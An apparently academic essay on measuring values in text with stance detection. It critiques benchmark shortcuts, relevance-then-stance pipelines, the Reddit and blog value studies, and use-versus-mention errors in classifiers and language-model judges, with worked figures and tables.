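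A text can express a stance on a target without naming it. About 65% of the abortion tweets contain none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice", but readers could infer a position from lines such as "The pregnant are more than walking incubators". The correct label also depends on how the target is worded. If the target were "pro-life movement", the label for that tweet would change from support to oppose.

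Readers marked fewer than 1% of the tweets as neutral, so Mohammad and colleagues merged "neutral" and "no clue" into one label, "neither". This puts off-topic texts in the same class as neutral discussion of the target. That hardly matters to someone counting a candidate's supporters, but a researcher who measures values needs to tell the two apart.

*Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) introduced VAST, a dataset that covers many more targets. Its comments come from the debate pages of *The New York Times*, and its topics are noun phrases. According to *TATA* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023), the training set pairs 1,845 comments with more than 4,600 topics, and the test set includes 600 topics that never occur in training. A classifier that does well on those topics has learned something about stance in general. Hanley and Durumeric's model reached an F1 of 0.771 on them,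 up from 0.723 for the best earlier model.

VAST has a neutral label, but *OpenStance* (2022) points out that its neutral examples use randomly picked topics. In Hanley and Durumeric's example, a sentence praising Abraham Lincoln as a potential president is neutral towards fruit. Such data gives a classifier few examples of texts like sentence D, about the survey on customs, which is entirely on topic but takes no side.

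### Classifiers that never see the target

A classifier can score well on the SemEval data without being given the target of the stance. The table gives results on the same 1,249 test tweets, which cover every target except Trump. The score is the average of the F1 for support and the F1 for opposition, multiplied by 100.

| Classifier | Reads the tweet | Knows the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
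| Most common label for each target | No | Yes | 65.22 |
| One word-and-letter-pattern classifier for all targets | Yes | No | 62.06 |
| A separate word-and-letter-pattern classifier for each target | Yes | Yes | 68.98 |
| Best of the 19 teams in the competition | Yes | Yes | 67.82 |
| BERT given only the tweet | Yes | No | 67.84 |
| BERT given the tweet and the target | Yes | Yes | 69.21 |

The program in the top row labels every climate tweet as support and every other tweet as opposition, and it would have finished close behind the winning team. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and Qin, 2022) reports the BERT results, in which giving BERT the target improved its score by only 1.4 points.

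This shortcut works because each tweet in the data is paired with only one target, and its words usually indicate which one. A tweet about deleted emails is almost certainly about Clinton, and most of the Clinton tweets oppose her, so the classifier can learn to link emails with opposition without identifying the writer's opinion of anyone. When Yuan and colleagues tested BERT on a sarcastic tweet about Clinton's transparency, it classified the tweet as "against" Clinton, the feminist movement and atheism.

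When they replaced the targets throughout the test set, the two BERT versions' scores finally diverged, with 47.08 for the version that was given the target and 32 for the one that wasn't. On tweets about Trump, who was not a target in either version's training data, the scores were 28.12 and 11.42. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Stance Detection Benchmark*, found a similar weakness in models trained on ten stance datasets at once, whose performance dropped severely after simple changes to the test texts. They suspect that the models had learned biases from several of the datasets.

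Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by subtraction. They trained a model with an extra branch that sees only the tweet. To make a prediction, they computed

adjusted score = score from tweet and target − score from tweet alone

for each label and chose the label with the highest result. If angry wording pushes both scores towards "oppose" by the same amount, it cancels out. The repaired model, which also used a refined way of training the extra branch, scored 56.92 on replaced targets and 40.80 on Trump, and improved slightly on the original test, to 71.45. It still failed when the researchers negated the target, scoring 17.99. None of the ten models they tested got above 26 there.

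A value classifier could learn the same shortcut. If most of the training texts about obedience are complaints, it may learn to label anything about obedience as opposition, including a neutral report. Its output would look like a stance because it has a sign, but it would still depend on the topic. A target-blind scorer also has to give every value in a sentence the same answer, so it can't correctly score a sentence like "I'm glad we dropped the old customs and tried something new", which opposes tradition and supports stimulation.

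Many published classifiers avoid the problem by fixing the target in advance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) notes that most work on the SemEval data trains a separate model for each target. Measuring ten values this way would require ten sets of labeled texts, each with enough support, opposition and neutral discussion that the topic alone doesn't predict the label.

### What language models can do

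Texts that mention two rivals are a good test of whether a scorer uses the target. Suppose every tweet in a sample supports Joe Biden exactly as much as it opposes Donald Trump. A scorer that ignores the target gives each tweet the same score whether the target is Biden or Trump. If those scores correlate at 0.5 with people's ratings of stance towards Biden, they must correlate at −0.5 with people's ratings of stance towards Trump.

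*Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, *Political Analysis*, 2025) included 126 such tweets among 626 from ordinary users around the 2020 US election. Two people rated each tweet's stance from −1 to 1. GPT-4o, prompted with the target and given no further training, had a correlation of 0.783 with the human ratings. The sentiment lexicon VADER had a correlation of −0.1 for Biden in tweets that mention both him and Trump. The best of the smaller trained models reached 0.54 on tweets that mention only Biden. Nearly all methods did worse when a tweet named both men.

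Prompts that asked for a tweet's sentiment without naming a target gave much poorer results than prompts that asked for its stance, especially on tweets about both men. Further training on human ratings for the same target gave the best results, though it helped GPT-4o less than older models.

In these tests the researcher supplies the target. Someone scoring values in a large collection usually doesn't know which values a text is about and has to identify them too. Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, had models read posts from a moderated political forum on Reddit, choose from 138 targets, or none, and then give the stance. The best setup, OpenAI's o3 with a few examples and short definitions of the targets, reached an F1 of 0.76 for the target and 0.87 for the stance.

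When o3 had picked the right target, it correctly labeled 93% of positive posts and 88% of negative ones, but only 69% of neutral ones. It tended to read weak cues as a position. For example, one post asked why the Democratic Party doesn't treat campaign finance reform as a major issue, and o3 labeled it as criticism of the party, while the annotators took it as a question. The annotators also had trouble with neutral posts. They agreed on the target for 568 of 1,084 posts but disagreed about the stance in 183 of those. In 149 of the 183, one of them had chosen "neutral".

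The F1 scores are somewhat inflated because Togay and colleagues drew the 200 test posts from the 385 on which two annotators had agreed about both target and stance. On 20 posts where annotators had disagreed, o3 matched an expert's label 12 times, gave another reasonable answer 3 times and was wrong 5 times. But GPT-4o and o3 are no longer recent models, and current ones may well do better.

### Relevance first, then stance

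Two-step scoring first classifies whether a text is relevant to a value, then classifies its stance only if it is. This fits the formula R × T and distinguishes a zero for an irrelevant text from a zero for a relevant text that takes no stance. A researcher can also use a classifier that needs little compute to discard most of a large collection, such as a set of training documents, and a more thorough one for the rest.

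The design depends heavily on the relevance step because most texts have nothing to do with any given value. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts concern tradition. A relevance classifier finds 160 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or 490 posts. The stance classifier then receives 650 posts, about 75% of which are unrelated to tradition. If it can answer only "support" or "oppose", it will assign a stance towards tradition to all 490 unrelated posts. Adding a "neutral or unrelated" option to the stance classifier would catch many of these mistakes.

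### Borenstein and colleagues' two classifiers

Borenstein and colleagues applied the two-step design to 11,616 Reddit communities, or subreddits. They collected posts and comments from January to August 2022 and kept those with at least ten words and ten upvotes, up to 1,000 per subreddit. This gave them almost nine million texts.

Their training data came largely from ValueNet, which labels a scenario as in line with a value (1), against it (−1) or unrelated to it (0). Like van der Meer and colleagues, they merged 1 and −1 into a single "present" class for their relevance classifier, because the dataset they combined with ValueNet records only relevance. But they then trained a second classifier on only the 1 and −1 examples to tell the two apart.

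Both classifiers take the name of a value followed by the text as input. The relevance classifier gives a separate probability for each of Schwartz's ten values. If a value's probability is above 0.5, the stance classifier scores the text's stance towards that value between −1 and 1.

To check the relevance classifier, three annotators ranked sets of three texts by how strongly they expressed a value. The classifier's rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with theirs, compared with 0.63 among the annotators. To check the stance classifier, two annotators labeled 200 texts, 20 for each value, as positive, negative or neither. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.72 against the final labels, which the annotators produced by settling their disagreements.

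That 0.72 leaves out every text that the annotators labeled neutral or unrelated. The stance classifier has no neutral option, so it would have gotten all of these wrong, but in actual use it has to score them too. For example, one post explained that the Tetris tune is a Russian folk song about courtship, and the classifier rated the post as positive towards tradition. The post is arguably about tradition, but its writer is only sharing a fact.

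The annotators' agreement also varied a lot between values. Kappa was 0.77 for hedonism and stimulation and 0.67 for tradition, but 0.26 for universalism and −0.27 for self-direction, which is worse than chance. These figures are rough because each value had 20 texts. Still, a classifier's score for self-direction means little if two people with the same instructions can't agree on the labels.

The instructions may be the biggest problem for anyone who wants to measure endorsement. Annotators had to choose "negative" if a text describes someone disregarding or breaking the value, so the label records what happened to the value in the story. For example, one text labeled negative towards conformity mentions a police report about a man beating his girlfriend. The man broke a norm, but the writer seems to be condemning him for it, which makes T = +1.

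This could help explain why Borenstein and colleagues found a negative stance towards tradition in r/religion, and even in r/monarchism. It seems more likely that monarchists on Reddit complain about other people abandoning tradition than that many of them dislike it. The classifier learned from ValueNet and never saw the annotators' instructions, so the instructions can't have caused such misreadings, but the test would have counted many of the misreadings as correct.

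Comparisons with surveys don't settle whether the stance step works. Across US states, state subreddits' relevance scores for tradition had a correlation of 0.55 with a survey of conservatism and 0.63 with one of religiosity, but relevance scores don't measure stance. Across 32 countries, the Reddit scores for the ten values had an average correlation of −0.03 with Schwartz's questionnaire. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents and behave differently online.

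### When a few posts define a community

Borenstein and colleagues average relevance over all of a community's texts, but stance only over the relevant ones:

average stance = (sum of the stance scores of relevant texts) / (number of relevant texts)

This formula measures which side a community's members take when they bring up tradition, but not how much the community supports tradition. Two invented communities illustrate the difference. For simplicity, every relevant post in them scores either +1 or −1.

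| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts relevant to tradition | 4 | 600 |
| Supporting / opposing | 3 / 1 | 450 / 150 |
| Average stance over relevant posts | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Average endorsement over all posts | +0.002 | +0.30 |
| Average stance after adding 20 neutral posts | +0.08 | +0.48 |

Tradition is a major theme in B and rarely comes up in A, yet both have an average stance of +0.50. Borenstein and colleagues call a community positive towards a value if its average is above 0.2, so both would count as positive. If one supporter in A had opposed tradition instead, A's average would have dropped to zero.

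Small samples are a particular problem when ranking communities. Suppose opinion in a community is evenly split. If only four posts are relevant, there is a 12.5% chance that all four take the same side, which would put the community at the very top or bottom of the ranking. With 20 relevant posts, the chance is about one in 500,000. A ranking of thousands of communities by average stance will therefore tend to put those with the fewest relevant posts at both ends. Borenstein and colleagues were surprised to find r/TheHague among the communities most positive towards hedonism. The score may reflect the community's actual views, but this is hard to judge without knowing how many posts it is based on.

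The last row of the table shows a simple fix, which is to add 20 imaginary neutral posts to every community before averaging. This pulls the averages of small samples towards zero and barely changes those of large ones. The choice of 20 is arbitrary. Publishing the number of relevant posts next to each average would also help, and it takes no extra work.

### Generative Psychometrics for Values

Ye and colleagues add a step before judging relevance. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), first uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to break a long text into *perceptions*, short statements that each express one view, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A perception should make sense without the rest of the text and should describe the person being measured, so a blogger's remark about a friendly deskmate shouldn't count as evidence that the blogger is friendly.

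A second model, ValueLlama, then scores each perception s for each value v. Ye and colleagues made it by training Llama-3-8B to answer two questions: whether the perception is relevant to the value, and whether it supports the value, opposes it or does neither. The weight is

w = p(support | v, s) − p(oppose | v, s)

if the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the most likely stance is support or oppose. Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured for that perception. With probabilities of 0.7 for support, 0.2 for neither and 0.1 for opposition, for example, the weight is 0.6. A person's score for a value is the average of the weights.

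The weight measures the model's confidence, not how strongly someone holds a value, so "Tradition has its uses" and "Tradition is sacred" could both get a weight close to 1. Averaging also causes the same problem as on Reddit. If a blogger wrote 99 neutral perceptions about tradition and one supportive one with a weight of 0.9, the blogger's score would be 0.9, because the neutral ones are left out of the average instead of counting as zero.

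Ye and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire-style items for 50 values it had not seen in training. They compared it with GPT-4 Turbo and Kaleido, an earlier model trained to judge the relevance and stance of values.

| Model | Relevance accuracy | Stance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |

These results are good, but the test was easy. Of the 200 items, 146 support their value and 54 oppose it, so a program that always answered "support" would get 73% of the stances right. None of the items are neutral, the class that o3 and the human annotators had the most trouble with. Every item is also associated with a value, so if the test contained no unrelated pairs, a program that always answered "relevant" would get a perfect score for relevance. ValueLlama also had an advantage over its rivals because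 its training included other items from the same collection.

More generally, testing a scorer on questionnaire items makes it look more accurate than it would be on blog posts. Psychologists write the items to express one view clearly, without the irony, quotations and changes of subject that are common in blog posts. GPV's parser is meant to turn a post into something more like a questionnaire item, but this moves part of the difficulty into the parser. Annotators agreed that its output met the requirements in just over 85% of cases. If 85% of perceptions were usable and errors at the three steps were independent, all three steps would be correct about 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.915 = 70% of the time.

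### Comparing GPV with a dictionary

Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 791 blogs and compared its scores with those from Ponizovskiy and colleagues' Personal Values Dictionary, grouping the ten values into Schwartz's four broader ones. If both tools measured the same thing well, their scores for the same value should correlate strongly.

| Broader value | Includes | Correlation between GPV and the dictionary |
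|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | 0.04 |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | 0.07 |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | 0.04 |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | 0.09 |

With 791 blogs, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.07 in either direction, so only the last one can be distinguished from zero, and it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Ye and colleagues concede that the correlations are not strong but count them as support for GPV because they have the expected signs. That seems generous, since the scores are close to unrelated.

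It would also be wrong to conclude that GPV doesn't work. The dictionary at best estimates R, while GPV estimates T by averaging the stance of the perceptions that take a side. Some bloggers who write about religion constantly are devout, and others are furious with their church. Two perfect tools, one for R and one for T, could therefore have a correlation of zero, but so could two tools if one or both were bad.

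Ye and colleagues support GPV with the example of a blog post in which a student enjoys a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. GPV detects achievement in the post, while the dictionary finds no achievement words. The example is convincing, but it is only one post, and GPV's developers chose it. They also report that men and women each score higher on the values that their sex usually ranks higher in surveys. A tool that measured only topic might produce the same result, since men and women may write about different things.

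A third measure that doesn't come from the blogs, such as the bloggers' own answers to a value questionnaire, would be much more informative. Ponizovskiy and colleagues made that comparison for the dictionary and found only small correlations. If GPV's correlations were clearly higher on the same essays, that would be strong evidence for adding the stance step.

### One question with three answers

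*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) combines the two steps into one. Its classifier takes a text and a statement of a value, such as "Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns", and labels the text as resonating with the statement, contradicting it or neutral. The neutral label covers both unrelated and balanced texts, which Kaleido and ValueLlama can distinguish because they predict relevance separately.

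The classifier reached an F1 of 0.97 on test texts from a corpus of value statements that had also supplied part of its training data. On the SemEval tweets, its average F1 for support and opposition was 0.80 for the five original targets and 0.65 for Trump, improving on the best 2016 teams, which scored 0.68 and 0.56. The drop from 0.97 shows how much a test on tidy text from a familiar source can overstate a scorer's performance on tweets from another dataset.

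Their way of reporting results is better than averaging stance over relevant texts. For each statement, they give the share of all texts that resonate with it and the share that contradict it. Community A would get 0.3% and 0.1%, and community B 45% and 15%, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Two separate shares also distinguish a divided community from an indifferent one, while an average stance near zero could mean either.

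Friedman and colleagues recommend treating the detected values as plausible implications of a text rather than attributing them to its author. They also advise against using the method to judge or classify individuals. This advice is sensible for any of these classifiers because the human labelers often disagree.

### When both sides claim the value

Stance detection works best with concrete targets. Togay and colleagues grouped their 138 targets and found that o3 identified the right target with an F1 of 0.93 for well-known politicians and 0.60 for trust and institutions, though each group had fewer than 30 posts. Most values are at least as abstract as trust, and opponents in a dispute often appeal to the same value.

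Friedman and colleagues saw this when they had GPT-4 write comments for and against requiring standardized tests for college admission. The two sides disagreed about whether the tests were any good, but both strongly supported fairness in admissions. In comments for and against more government regulation of business, both sides again supported fairness and considered monopolies harmful.

Consider two residents arguing about street cameras. One writes, "We need cameras on every corner so people can walk home safely." The other writes, "Cameras on every corner make us less safe, because the next government could use them against us." The correct stance depends on the target:

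| Target | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +1 | +1 |
| The city should install street cameras | +1 | −1 |
| Safety matters more than privacy | Probably +1 | Unclear |

Labeling the second resident an opponent of security confuses a value with a policy. A classifier can easily learn this mistake if most of the training texts that mention security come from people who want more cameras and police. The correct score for both residents is +1, although a researcher can't learn from these scores what divides them.

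Burnham (2024), in *Stance detection*, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition. Researchers using this definition have to specify the proposition, which texts are relevant to it and what counts as support. This is useful for measuring values because researchers must choose between the rows of the table. The last row is probably closest to what psychologists mean by a value priority, since most people want both safety and privacy but differ in which they would give up first. Few writers state that priority directly.

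Before adding a stance classifier, a researcher could read a sample of texts and check how often people reject the value. If almost everyone who mentions security favors it, a stance step will mostly add errors. Tradition and conformity have plenty of open opponents, so a stance step is much more likely to be worthwhile for them.

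## Quoted, reported and fictional speech

The two residents who argued about street cameras each spoke for themselves. Many texts contain the stances of several people. In sentence E, "'Keep the customs your grandparents handed down,' he said, and he was wrong", the quoted man supports tradition and the writer opposes it. Besides a target, then, a stance has a *holder*, the person who takes it. With h for the holder, the formula for endorsement becomes

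endorsement by h = R × Tₕ

Averaging the man's +1 and the writer's −1 would give zero, which describes neither of them.

Human labels can also fail to reflect who holds a view. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) describes a collection of tweets in which any tweet that quoted a hateful one was labelled "hate speech", even if the person quoting it did so to object. About 30% of the tweets with that label contain "RT", the usual sign of a retweet. A classifier trained on such labels will classify quoted hate speech as the view of the person quoting it, and a test on the same labels will count this as correct.

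### Use, mention and commitment

Philosophers distinguish *using* an expression from *mentioning* it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses "Jim" to refer to a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to refer to the word itself. The logicians Willard Quine and Alfred Tarski described a view on which a whole quotation works like a name, so the words inside it contribute no more to its meaning than "let" does to "letters". This view is incomplete, so a value scorer can't simply delete everything between quotation marks.

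Donald Davidson pointed out that people can use and mention the same words at once. A blogger who writes that we should keep the customs that "hold this village together" is borrowing someone's phrase and also means it. Speech has no quotation marks, much informal writing omits them, and a reporter can avoid them by writing that a man told everyone to keep the customs. Philosophers still disagree about exactly where to draw the line between use and mention. For scoring values, the broad sense of mention defined earlier works best because it also covers reports without quotation marks.

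Linguists study the related question of whether a writer is committed to a claim. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, give the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer is committed to the claim that the company said this, but not to the claim that the routers are being phased out. The company, a *nested source*, is committed to that second claim.

Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on a corpus with labels of this kind. The best F1 was 78.9% for the author's commitments but only 25.3% for those of nested sources. The test was strict, requiring an exact match on the event, source and label. Still, of the 326 errors they sorted for the best model on nested sources, 123 had the wrong source, often because the model named the author instead. Current models may do better.

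A writer can assert a fact without endorsing a value. Someone who writes "My neighbors keep every custom their grandparents handed down" asserts a fact about the neighbors, but may admire or pity them.

### Replies that quote what they oppose

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often models confuse use and mention. Their data pairs each piece of *counterspeech*, a reply that challenges a hateful or false statement, with the statement it answers. For example, one post calls a COVID vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply says this is inaccurate. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a reply and its statement averaged 3.4 words.

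The team asked models to say whether a text uses or mentions the harmful language. They also gave models the ordinary moderation task of deciding whether a text is hateful, or whether it is misinformation. The table shows GPT-4's error rates.

| Question | Errors on replies | Errors on original statements |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hateful language used or mentioned? | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| Is the misinformation used or mentioned? | 23.4% | 3.9% |
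| Is the text hateful? | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Is the text misinformation? | 10.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-4 often labeled a reply harmless without identifying it as a mention. But it was more likely to wrongly flag replies it had misclassified as use. Across both topics, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of these replies and 4.5% of the others. For hate speech alone, the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. One error also may not have caused the other, since some replies may simply be hard to interpret.

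Other results look like a topic confound. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged text about Jews more often than text about migrants, whether the text attacked the group or defended it. It caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jews and 54% of those about migrants, and it wrongly flagged 14.2% of the replies about hatred of Jews and 0.4% of those about hatred of migrants.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of the rest, although quotation marks ought to make errors less likely. Few replies had any. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. GPT-4 made fewer errors on replies with blunt words such as "fake" or "lying".

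The team then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt. Some prompts included labeled examples, some included a definition and an instruction that quoting hate to rebut it isn't hateful, and some included all of these plus a request to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | False statements caught |
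|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| With definition and instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| With all of these and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt removed 83% of the false alarms for hate speech and 59% of those for misinformation, and only slightly increased the number of harmful statements missed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same prompt caused more misses, cutting the share of false statements the model caught by about a quarter.

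### Newer models

Smaller models did much worse than GPT-4 on a similar test. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases for hate-speech detectors. On replies that quote hate in order to counter it, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. All three did better when the reply referred to the hateful statement without quoting it, with error rates of 80%, 69% and 42%.

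*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) used tests of this kind in eight languages spoken in Southeast Asia, with o3, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models. Without further training, the models generally handled threats and slurs well and scored lowest on replies that quote or refer to hate to condemn it. o3 performed best overall, with F1 scores between 80 and 89 depending on the language.

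For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 416 test items in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Many form minimal pairs in which the same slur appears once in an insult and once in a condemnation. The best of their simple word-based classifiers got both halves right in 82% of these pairs, while a frontier model made no errors on any of the 416 items. However, the frontier model had helped to write the test, and Yadav and Bhardwaj call its score an optimistic ceiling.

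Their labels also raise a problem for scoring values, because they count "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" as not. A witness could write the first sentence to report an insult. The frontier model marked two sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. A rule that treats reporting without condemning as endorsement would misclassify Sentence D, which only reports a survey question about customs.

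Ordinary posts are harder to classify than test items. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on a representative sample of tweets. The model found a large share of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones. This is partly because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. When a category is rare, as with posts about tradition, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. The older classifiers in the study wrongly flagged some tweets that quoted hate, but the team didn't sort GPT-5.1's errors by cause.

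Good current models can probably tell use from mention in short, explicit cases, especially when the prompt explains the difference. The error rates may not apply to values, because developers train models to be wary of slurs and health misinformation but not of words like "customs".

### Counting reports as assertions

Asking a judge model the wrong question can produce the same error, even if the model is capable. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier finding for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. In the experiments, teams of three language-model agents planned a trip, and one agent in each team had the wrong destination. When all the agents could read each other's messages, the judge's count of false statements rose sharply, and Rodrigues concluded that the error was spreading. But the judge flagged any statement that conflicted with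 the facts, even when a planner was pointing out that the booking record named the wrong city.

Rodrigues then had three judges from different companies label whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own or attributed it to someone else. A score that counts every mention is the sum of the two, so the effect of sharing messages splits in the same way:

change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

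+0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220 (rounded)

The change in assertions was not distinguishable from zero. The judges found that 49 of 50 messages from the misinformed agent's teammates attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, and that none asserted it. People still need to check these labels, and later runs with other judges gave slightly mixed results. But the same judges produced all three numbers, so a better judge given the original question would not have prevented the mistake.

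The split works for values as well. Suppose 30% of a newspaper's articles and 20% of a group of bloggers' posts mention support for tradition, but the writers themselves express that support in 2% of the articles and 18% of the posts. The newspaper is then 10 points ahead on mentions and 16 points behind on support in the writers' own voice.

### Six cases

The line "Keep the customs your grandparents handed down" could appear in any of these texts. The third column gives the stance a scorer should assign to the author, based on the line and its immediate context.

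| Text | Who supports tradition | Author's T | What the scorer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report of a mayor's speech | The mayor | 0 | Who published it, and the rest of the article |
| Rebuttal (sentence E) | The quoted man | −1 | Where the quotation ends and what the reply rejects |
| Novel in which the villain says it | The villain | Unknown | That it is fiction, and how the story treats the villain |
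| Satire | A voice the writer puts on | Usually −1 | That it is satire, and what it mocks |
| Summary written on request | The author of the original | 0 | The request and the original |
| A model playing a village elder | The elder | Unknown | The instructions for the role |

A mayor's words quoted in a news article don't show that the publisher agrees with them, but the same quotation would count as endorsement in the mayor's own newsletter, so the scorer has to know who published it. A reporter can also take a side without stating an opinion. "The mayor pointed out that the customs hold the village together" presents the claim as true, while "the mayor claimed" distances the reporter from it. Other signs, such as who gets the last word, appear only in the full article. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) therefore infers an article's stance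 from its segments, whereas much earlier research looked only at headlines.

**Rebuttals.** A reader can tell from sentence E alone that the writer rejects the quotation, but a program that splits texts into short pieces can separate the quotation from "he was wrong" and score it as support. A writer can also reject a statement without rejecting the value in it. If the man had said, "Keep our customs by banning the newcomers' festival", a writer who called him wrong might love the old customs and object only to the ban. T would then be 0, or +1 if the writer went on to defend the customs.

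When a magistrate in a novel calls obedience the only virtue a village needs, the line is evidence of the magistrate's values. The author may want readers to despise him or may later show that he was right, and the scene alone often doesn't show which. In a study of authors' values, the safest approach is to record dialogue under the character's name and leave the author's stance blank unless someone has read the whole book. A first-person narrator needs the same treatment, even though the narrator says "I" throughout.

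**Satire.** Satire can voice a view the writer rejects without quotation marks or a second speaker, as in "By all means let us keep every custom our grandparents handed down, starting with the leeches." In their 1981 paper on irony, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson explain irony as a kind of mention, in which speakers echo a thought to show what they think of it. The leeches make the irony clear in this example, but readers may recognize a subtler piece only from the publication it appeared in or the writer's other work. A scorer that receives only the text will give such a piece +1.

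**Summaries.** Suppose a user pastes in a sermon and asks a model for a one-sentence summary. The model answers, "Old customs bind families together, and we should keep them." Without the request, this looks like the model's own opinion. With the sermon at hand, a researcher can compare the two:

shift = T of the summary − T of the original

A faithful summary has a shift of 0, however strongly the sermon supports tradition. If a model regularly rewrote criticism of tradition as neutral prose, the average shift would be positive, which would be evidence about the model.

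In role-play, a user may ask a model to play an elder who defends the old ways. The model's lines then show that it follows instructions and can write such a character. The instructions may be many messages back or missing from the researcher's records. Auditors should mark these lines as the character's and score the model's values on what it writes in its own voice. They can also learn from whether the model accepts the role, adds a warning, or drops the character when the user asks for real advice. If the user asks only for "a villain" and the model makes every villain a traditionalist, that choice is the model's own.

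Who endorses a value depends on who holds the stance. But texts containing quoted, reported or fictional speech may still affect a model trained on them, whoever holds the stance.

### What people choose to quote

A writer who only quotes others may still be expressing values. An editor who prints ten speeches in praise of the old customs and none against them has taken a side, though every article scores T = 0. People can also present their own views as other people's, as in "I'm only repeating what everyone says about the newcomers". Gligorić and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own remedy, noting that people can mention harmful language to disguise what they mean and tend to challenge statements from political opponents more than those from their own side. An instruction to excuse all mentions would miss some of these cases.

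A writer's choice of what to quote carries information, but each quotation shouldn't be counted as an endorsement, because people often quote what they oppose. An atheist forum may quote scripture more than a newspaper does, and a group that monitors hate speech will quote a great deal of it. Before using quotations as evidence of a writer's values, a researcher should at least separate those the writer rebuts from those the writer leaves unchallenged.

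Selection also needs a comparison with what the writer could have quoted. Suppose 12 people speak at a village meeting, six for the old customs and six against, and the local paper quotes five supporters and one opponent. Then

selection = share of supporters among those quoted − share among those who spoke = 5/6 − 6/12 = +0.33

If ten of the 12 speakers had been supporters, the same article would score 0. A reporter who picked six of the evenly divided speakers at random would still favor one side at least this heavily about 8% of the time. One article is therefore weak evidence of a slant, but the same imbalance across 50 meetings would be hard to explain by chance.

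A study should score what a person or model selects to quote separately from the stance they take, when they chose freely and the researcher knows what else was available. This applies to newspapers, feeds that rank posts and models that pick their own sources for an answer. The two scores should be reported side by side, because combining them would make it impossible to tell an editor who promotes a view from a critic who keeps quoting it. When a user gives a model one sermon to summarize, the model has made no selection to score.

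## Language models as judges of values in model answers

A language-model judge can read the user's request together with the answer, so it can tell, for example, that a line praising old customs summarizes a sermon the user pasted in. In the study where people debated a chatbot, a judge also tracked changes of mind better than embeddings did. But a judge's labels depend on the question in its prompt, and researchers don't always make clear whether they want the values an answer discusses or those it supports.

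### Setting up a judge

A researcher has to choose the judge's labels, unit of text, output format and instructions. The labels can come from a fixed list. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Schwartz's ten values to compare human debates with model-generated ones. Huang and colleagues instead let the judge name each value in one to four words. Free labels can reveal values nobody thought to list, but they produce thousands of overlapping names, such as "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision".

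Studies differ in how much text the judge scores at once. Huang and colleagues give it a whole conversation, so it has the context to recognize when the assistant is quoting someone or playing a role. The drawback is that an assistant that defends old customs in its first answer and gives them up in its third gets a single list of values for the whole conversation. Li and colleagues have the judge score one premise at a time, paired with the claim the speaker is defending.

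The output can be a list, a choice between options or a score. Li and colleagues have the judge score each value from 0 to 1 and turn the scores into shares:

share of value v = score of v / sum of the scores of all ten values

The shares show which values dominate an argument, but not how strongly it involves any of them. A premise that scores 0 for everything except tradition gets a share of 1 for tradition, whether its tradition score is 0.1 or 0.9. The shares don't show stance either. Li and colleagues found that model-generated debates invoke at least as many values as human ones. They say that they aren't inferring what a model believes, and they are right not to, since the generated debates argue both sides of every topic.

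*Poli-Bias* (2026) measures bias in answers about international conflicts and requires the judge to support its scores with quotes. Researchers who measure values could do the same, because a person can quickly check whether the quoted words express a position or only mention the subject.

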